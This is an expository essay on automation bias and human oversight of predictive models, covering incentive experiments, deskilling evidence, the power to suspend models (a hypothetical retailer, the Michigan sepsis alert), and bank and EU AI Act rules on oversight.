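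The result is less certain for professionals. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran a similar test with 25 airline pilots and found that telling them they would be accountable made no clear difference. But pilots who already felt responsible for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. That feeling may come from character or training rather than from anything a manager tells them.

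Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, propose paying for independent judgement. Let P_AI and P_H be the chances that the AI and the person are right, γ the reward for a correct decision, β the penalty for a wrong one, and λ the effort of working out the answer. A person who cares only about these will accept the AI's answer when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

If the buyer values getting an order right rather than wrong at 10, and avoiding the effort of judging it herself (λ) at 1, she will accept a model up to ten percentage points less accurate than she is. A bonus for correct independent answers removes this distortion if it equals λ/P_H, where P_H is her chance of being right. If she is right 80% of the time, the bonus is 1.25. In practice nobody knows λ, and it varies from person to person.

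The researchers gave 180 people up to five minutes to label 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's label and its confidence, then either accepted the label or chose one themselves from 16 options. One group earned 6 pence for each correct label. The second earned 3 pence, plus another 3 if they had chosen the label themselves. The third earned 3 pence, plus another 6 if they had chosen the label themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

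| | No bonus | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's label without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photographs labelled | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Correct labels per person (approximate) | 16.3 | 17.0 | 15.4 |

Both bonuses made people far more independent, but neither made much difference to overall accuracy. The targeted bonus helped most where people were better than the AI, raising accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%. It also made the work more demanding, and participants offered it averaged about one fewer correct label than those without a bonus.

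Holstein and colleagues report that the one-point gain in accuracy is statistically significant, but there is good reason to doubt this. A gap of 0.09 standard deviations between two groups of 60 people would normally give a test statistic of about 0.5. They report 5.0, after weighting participants by how precisely each could be measured. The larger gain where people beat the AI would also normally fall short of significance with groups this small. The drop in acceptance is large enough that these doubts don't apply to it.

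Some participants admitted answering for themselves only to collect the bonus, even when they agreed with the AI. By the paper's measure, 45% of people's answers were of this kind when every photograph carried a bonus, against 17% without a bonus. The measure overstates the gaming because it counts answers that match the AI's label. People who attempt nearly every photograph will attempt many that the AI labelled correctly, and an honest answer to those will match.

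The targeted bonus depends on the model's confidence, which can stay high after tastes change, so the buyer would earn nothing extra for thinking about the long coats. Aiming the bonus at product groups with poor recent results would make more sense, though nobody in this experiment tried that. The delay that slows her learning would also delay her bonus, because nobody can tell in October whether she has earned it.

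### Keeping the skill to judge

These arrangements assume that staff can still make good decisions by themselves. As Bainbridge warned, that is doubtful once a system has done the work for years. The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI to point out suspicious growths. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

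The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The true drop is probably between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This was an observational study, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. Johan Hulleman, a University of Manchester researcher who studies how people rely on AI, doubted that three months was long enough for such doctors to lose their skill, and suggested that differences between the patients could have affected the result. The centres also became busier, with 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those done with the AI. With the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the earlier 28.4%, though that difference alone could be due to chance. Since such systems generally raise detection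 in trials, the lower figures with and without the AI may have a shared cause, such as busier schedules or healthier patients.

If the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have lost concentration before they lost any skill. The researchers suggested that people who get used to AI support may become less motivated and less focused without it. A firm can restore attention quickly, perhaps by reminding staff that the model is off today, but a lost skill takes practice to rebuild.

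Research on pilots gives some idea of which skills fade first. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots' hand flying was mostly still good, even with little recent practice. Many had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without the map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Similarly, a buyer might remember how to place an order long after she has forgotten how to interpret slow sales in September.

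Experiments suggest that brief periods without automation can restore attention. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people fly a simulation while an automated system watched the engines. Participants were poor at noticing the system's failures, but caught significantly more of them after watching the engines themselves for ten minutes. The experiment lasted an afternoon at most, so it provides little evidence about skills that fade over years. The US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable, but its recommendation doesn't test whether the practice works.

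Having office staff regularly work without their predictive model is still mostly a proposal. The retailer could hide the forecast on a random 5% of orders and use the buyer's decision. On the figures used earlier, buyers working alone get 20% of orders wrong in ordinary weeks, against 11.5% when they can see and override the model, so the practice would add about four wrong orders per thousand. Suppose that without it their skill would decline until they got 35% wrong. The practice would then prevent 150 errors per thousand orders in any shifted week when the retailer handed ordering over to them. With 5% of weeks shifted, it would prevent more errors than it added if the retailer noticed the shift and handed over ordering in slightly more than half of those weeks. The 35% is a guess, and it is unknown whether one order in twenty is enough practice to prevent the decline.

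Under rotation, buyers would spend a few weeks a year in a shop or in a product group that has no model. This would refresh their frontline knowledge and their forecasting, but it would take them away from their suppliers, and there is little direct evidence that it preserves judgement. It may be most useful for junior buyers, who have yet to learn the skill.

In a rehearsal, the whole team does a day's ordering with the model switched off. Unlike a drill with planted cases, this tests whether the team can work without the forecasts at all. It shows, for example, whether anyone can still find last year's sales and how many of the eighty lines a buyer can get through by noon. If a buyer can get through only thirty, the firm can decide in advance which thirty matter most. Hospitals hold similar exercises for computer failures, which is evidence that rehearsals are practical but not that they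 improve anyone's predictions.

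## Assigning responsibility and the power to stop a model

Suppose the clothes chain's alarm goes off in September and the shops confirm that customers no longer want long coats. The data team thinks only the buying director can suspend the model, and the buying director assumes the data team has already done so, so the model stays in use and recommends another 400 coats.

The chain could have prevented this by settling four things before it relied on the model. It needed an owner, who would answer for how well the model worked and whether staff used it for its intended purpose. It needed a challenger, who had not built the model and gained nothing from its success, to look for reasons why it might be wrong. It also needed someone able to suspend the model, and a fallback for making acceptable decisions while the model was off.

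The power to suspend a model is much less useful if it takes weeks to use. On the figures used earlier, the retailer's buyers get 20% of orders wrong without the model. With it, they get 11.5% wrong in ordinary weeks and 31% in shifted ones. If ten buyers together place 800 orders a week, each week of delay after a shift adds 88 wrong orders, and each week of needless suspension adds 68. A committee that meets monthly would take about two weeks to act on average, which would add 176 wrong orders. The retailer could instead let one named analyst suspend the model for a week, then have the committee decide whether to extend the suspension. If the analyst was mistaken, suspending the model only for long coats would add fewer wrong orders than suspending it entirely.

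The case for suspending a model depends on how well the fallback performs. If the buyers were so out of practice that they got 35% of orders wrong by themselves, suspending the model would make things worse even in a week when conditions had changed.

The person who can suspend the model should not have a target that the model helps to meet. At Zillow, the managers who could have stopped the company overpaying for houses were trying to buy more of them. It also helps to write down in advance what would justify switching the model back on, because people who are tired of working without it may accept weak evidence that it works again.

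### The sepsis alert in Michigan

When the pandemic began, the University of Michigan's hospital had a committee with the power to stop a model. The hospital used an alert made by the software company Epic Systems to warn staff that a patient might be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Finlayson and colleagues (2021) describe what happened in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In April 2020 the alert was going off for patients who did not have sepsis. Covid-19 had changed the hospital's mix of patients and made fever a less reliable sign of bacterial sepsis, because far more fevers now came from a virus. The committee, which governed the hospital's clinical AI and was chaired by one of the letter's authors, took the alert out of use.

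The letter does not record who first reported the false alerts. Nurses and doctors were well placed to notice them, because they received the alerts and could examine the patients. The letter also mentions no replacement, so staff presumably relied on symptoms and test results alone to recognise sepsis. They had never stopped using these, which made the alert easier to give up than a model that has taken over a whole task.

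The hospital may not have lost much by switching off the alert. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the same model on the hospital's pre-pandemic patients. At the threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while flagging 18% of all patients, and only about one flagged patient in eight had sepsis. Switching off a more accurate alert would have been a harder decision. The published account comes partly from the committee's own chair, and it doesn't show how long the false alerts went on before the committee acted.

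### Bank guidance in three countries

Banks have the most detailed guidance on who should be responsible for a model. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other supervisors issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) on 17 April 2026. It replaced guidance from 2011 (SR 11-7).

SR 26-2 keeps the older guidance's central idea of effective challenge. This means critical review of a model by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get it changed. A reviewer who lacks any one of these will struggle to challenge the model effectively. A developer's deputy, for example, may understand the model but hesitate to criticise it.

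The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) compares SR 11-7 with the newer SR 26-2. SR 11-7 based effective challenge on "incentives, competence, and influence". SR 26-2 drops incentives from the definition, although it mentions conflicts of interest between the teams that build models and those that check them. It also omits SR 11-7's discussion of how to analyse overrides. It puts less weight on separate reporting lines, on the ground that validation depends on the rigour of the review, not the organisation chart. That is reasonable up to a point, but an outsider may need much longer to judge rigour than to check a reporting line.

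Under SR 26-2, monitoring should assess whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients or market conditions change. If it doesn't, the bank might adjust or rebuild it. The guidance also covers aggregate risk, which arises when several models share data, methods or assumptions. Suppose a lender uses one model to approve mortgages, another to price them and a third to decide how much to set aside for losses, and all three assume that house prices won't fall by more than 5%. Each might pass its own review, but a 10% fall would make them all wrong. Comparing the models with one another would be falsely reassuring, because they would agree.

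The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or adopt unsafe practices. The guidance sets no expectation that a bank keep a fallback or name a person who can suspend a model.

It also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions by themselves), because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use such systems. The OCC (2026) later issued a separate framework to help its examiners assess them. That framework covers procedures for suspending a system but creates no new requirements, according to the National Law Review's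 *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. Even so, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June 2026, citing unnamed sources, that examiners were asking banks whether they had "kill switches" and plans for failures.

British and Canadian guidance is more specific. The British guidance is the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023), and the Canadian is *Guideline E-23* (2025) from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI).

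| | United States: SR 26-2 | United Kingdom: SS1/23 | Canada: E-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Issued April 2026 | In effect since May 2024, amended April 2026 | Takes effect 1 May 2027 |
| Mainly for | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Banks allowed to use their own models to calculate capital requirements | All federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers |
| Named people | Those responsible for key activities | A senior manager for the whole framework and an owner for each model | An owner, reviewer and approver for each model that carries real risk |
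| If a model fails | Adjust or rebuild it | Consider restricting or banning its use | Have a contingency plan ready |
| Generative AI | Excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded |

The British principles come closest to assigning the power to stop a model. Under them, the people who control model risk need the authority to restrict a model's use, and validators should have access to the board. Banks should consider restrictions when tests show that a model has seriously missed its performance limits or is likely to. They should also report results with and without judgement-based adjustments, much as the Atlanta Fed did when imported gold distorted its growth estimate. A bank that keeps making the same adjustment should consider whether the model needs rebuilding.

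The April 2026 amendments left all this in place. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *LIAF01/26* (2026) explains that a bank does not have to meet the principles to get a model approved, and that it has twelve months to comply after its first approval. *LIAF01/26* also extends the principles to those banks' self-assessments of their stress-testing models.

Canada's guideline has the clearest provision for a fallback. Under it, institutions should plan for a model becoming unavailable, deteriorating or failing, and should keep retired models for a time as a benchmark or fallback. A retired model would help if the current one had a software fault, but it would be a poor fallback after a change in taste because its data are even older. The guideline also lists "excessive overrides" as a reason to retire a model, but an institution should first check whether those overrides were right.

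The 2017 version of OSFI's *Guideline E-23* covered only deposit-taking institutions, but the letter accompanying the current version shows that it now applies more widely. A bank could still follow all three documents without measuring how often its staff accept a wrong recommendation. Britain's principles include an analysis of overrides, but that would miss any errors that staff didn't override. The documents describe what supervisors consider good practice but give no evidence on which practices reduce losses.

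### One vendor's model at many firms

SR 26-2's aggregate risk concerns models within one bank, but a similar problem can affect a whole industry that rents its models from the same vendor. Suppose twenty lenders each use a model with a 5% chance of failing badly in any year. If they built the models separately and the failures are independent, one lender's model will fail each year on average, and the chance of five or more failing in the same year is about one in 400. If all twenty rent the same model, the average is the same, but each year there is a 5% chance that the model fails for all of them at once. Separate models trained on the same credit records would fall somewhere in between. Epic's sepsis alert is a partial example. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that daily alerts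 rose by 43% across the hospitals after their first Covid-19 patients arrived, although they had 35% fewer patients. Some of those alerts will have been right, since the remaining patients were sicker. When a shared model fails, a lender that compares itself with its rivals sees nothing unusual, and a borrower wrongly refused by one lender can't turn to another. However, a vendor with results from twenty lenders can notice a change sooner than any one of them could.

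### A legal duty to be aware of a bias

Unlike the bank guidance, the European Union's AI Act is binding law, and it names automation bias. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure. Providers must also enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. High-risk uses include scoring people's creditworthiness and selecting job applicants, but not ordering stock such as coats.

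Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk AI systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If deployers have reason to think a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use.

These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them in July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

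It is debatable whether anyone could enforce a duty concerning awareness of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that a provider cannot meet this duty merely by making awareness possible, for example with a warning in the manual, regardless of whether overseers take it in. They reason that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and that nobody can tell whether a warning works without checking its results. On their reading, evidence that overseers showed automation bias could count against the provider, which might then face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

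Proving the bias would still be difficult. Courts regularly infer states of mind, such as criminal intent, but one wrong approval is weak evidence of automation bias because a careful person could have made the same mistake. Psychologists normally need many decisions and an experiment to detect it, and Laux and Ruschemeier think that re-running a firm's oversight as an experiment would usually cost too much. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what overseers had been told and how long they spent on each case. A log showing that a loan officer approved 200 applications in half an hour would be useful evidence, though she might reply that the model's record justified her trust.

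A court would also need to know what the right decision was. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from other researchers, the provider of a hiring system expects women's selection rate to be at least 80% of men's. The system picks four of ten men and three of ten women, so the ratio is 75%. An employer could reasonably consider this fair, since picking one more woman would have made the rates equal. It's unclear whether an overseer who let the result pass made a mistake. Drills with planted cases would help because the right answers are known and the drills provide many more decisions to assess than a single dispute can.

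The Act also places the duty of awareness on the provider, while the deployer controls staff's workload, training and targets. A warning on a screen would do little for a case manager who risks dismissal if patients' stays differ from a forecast by more than 1%. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that Article 26, which doesn't mention automation bias, should oblige deployers to make overseers aware of it as well, which seems sensible. They also warn that providers may protect themselves by encouraging people to override the model too often. The Act doesn't name this opposite bias, and the harm from those mistakes would fall on the deployer and the people affected.

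Under other laws, the person who signs off a decision may not count as the one who made it. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it decisively, even when someone at the lender has the power to decide otherwise. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked at real authority instead of formal authority.

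In Britain, public law may already cover some over-reliance by officials. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, suggest that an official who unthinkingly follows a system's output may have unlawfully fettered her discretion or failed to inquire into the facts. When they wrote, courts had not yet applied these principles to automation bias. The principles govern public bodies, so they would not help someone refused a loan by a private bank.

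### Whether human oversight protects anyone

Some critics think that rules like Article 14 do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. As a result, he says, the policies give a false sense of security, make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed systems, and shift responsibility from agencies and vendors to frontline staff.

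The invented retailer shows how this could happen. A regulator would probably refuse a system that gets 40% of cases wrong, but might accept it if a person reviewed every case. With reviewers like the retailer's buyers, 31% of the final decisions would still be wrong.

Green wants an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case before the agency could adopt the system. He does not propose removing people from the process.

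Oversight sometimes works, as it did for the call workers in Allegheny County and for the car-parts merchants with new products. These examples are consistent with Green's argument, because his test requires evidence and they provide some. The Allegheny example also supports part of his argument, since the call workers apparently never found the fault behind the wrong scores.

A stronger objection is that an agency would gather its evidence before adopting the system, probably in stable conditions, and the results may not hold after conditions change. Approval would therefore need to expire or depend on repeated tests. Green's public review also has no obvious equivalent in a private firm, where the board would have to take that role.

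In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Johann Laux (2023) accepts that overseers are fallible and concludes that institutions should be designed on that assumption, with checks on the overseers. This reply is more persuasive than pointing to successful overseers, though a second layer of people can also fail, as Skitka's pairs of students did.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame, even after having little control over what happened, and this protects the system's reputation. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the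 pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the plane. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, and Elish argues that this drew attention away from how automation had shaped their skills and their task.

Her argument rests on a few detailed cases, and blame does not always fall this way. Following a model's recommendation can also protect a person from blame, as seems to have happened with some bail judges. Making no named person responsible for a model would not solve the problem either, because the firm may then fail to stop it.

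A better remedy is to hold people responsible only for what they can control. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz and colleagues propose that an effective overseer needs the power to change what the system does, adequate knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. The clothes buyer has the power to change an order, but she lacks the knowledge if nobody sends her the shop reports. Zillow's pricing staff had the knowledge but not the power. Making either of them the "responsible person" would create a crumple zone.

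### Questions for a board

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority expects a bank's board to challenge the output of its most important models and to know what will happen if those models deteriorate. Directors can do much of this without understanding the mathematics if they ask for evidence rather than assurances. An assurance that a member of staff reviews every decision, for example, doesn't show that the reviewer ever catches an error.

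| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Who owns this model, and who could suspend it tonight? | Two names, and a record of the last real or rehearsed suspension, including how long it took |
| Who has challenged it, and what changed as a result? | The latest independent review, the changes made since, and whom the reviewer reports to |
| What conditions did we build it for, and do they still hold? | The dates and types of case in its training data, and recent errors for each main group of cases |
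| How soon would we know that it had stopped working? | The usual wait for outcomes, and the time to the first report in a drill |
| Do staff correct its errors without spoiling its good decisions? | The catch rate and false-override rate, with the number of cases behind each |
| What happened to the last person who objected to it? | The log of objections, what the firm did about them, and the scorecards on which it judges staff |
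| What would we use if it were off tomorrow? | Results from a day's work without it, and a check that the fallback doesn't rely on the same data or assumptions |
| What would we lose by switching it off needlessly? | Error rates in ordinary conditions for staff alone, the model alone and the two together |
| Which of our other models, and which other firms, would fail with it? | A list of shared data, assumptions and vendors, and the vendor's account of who else uses the model |
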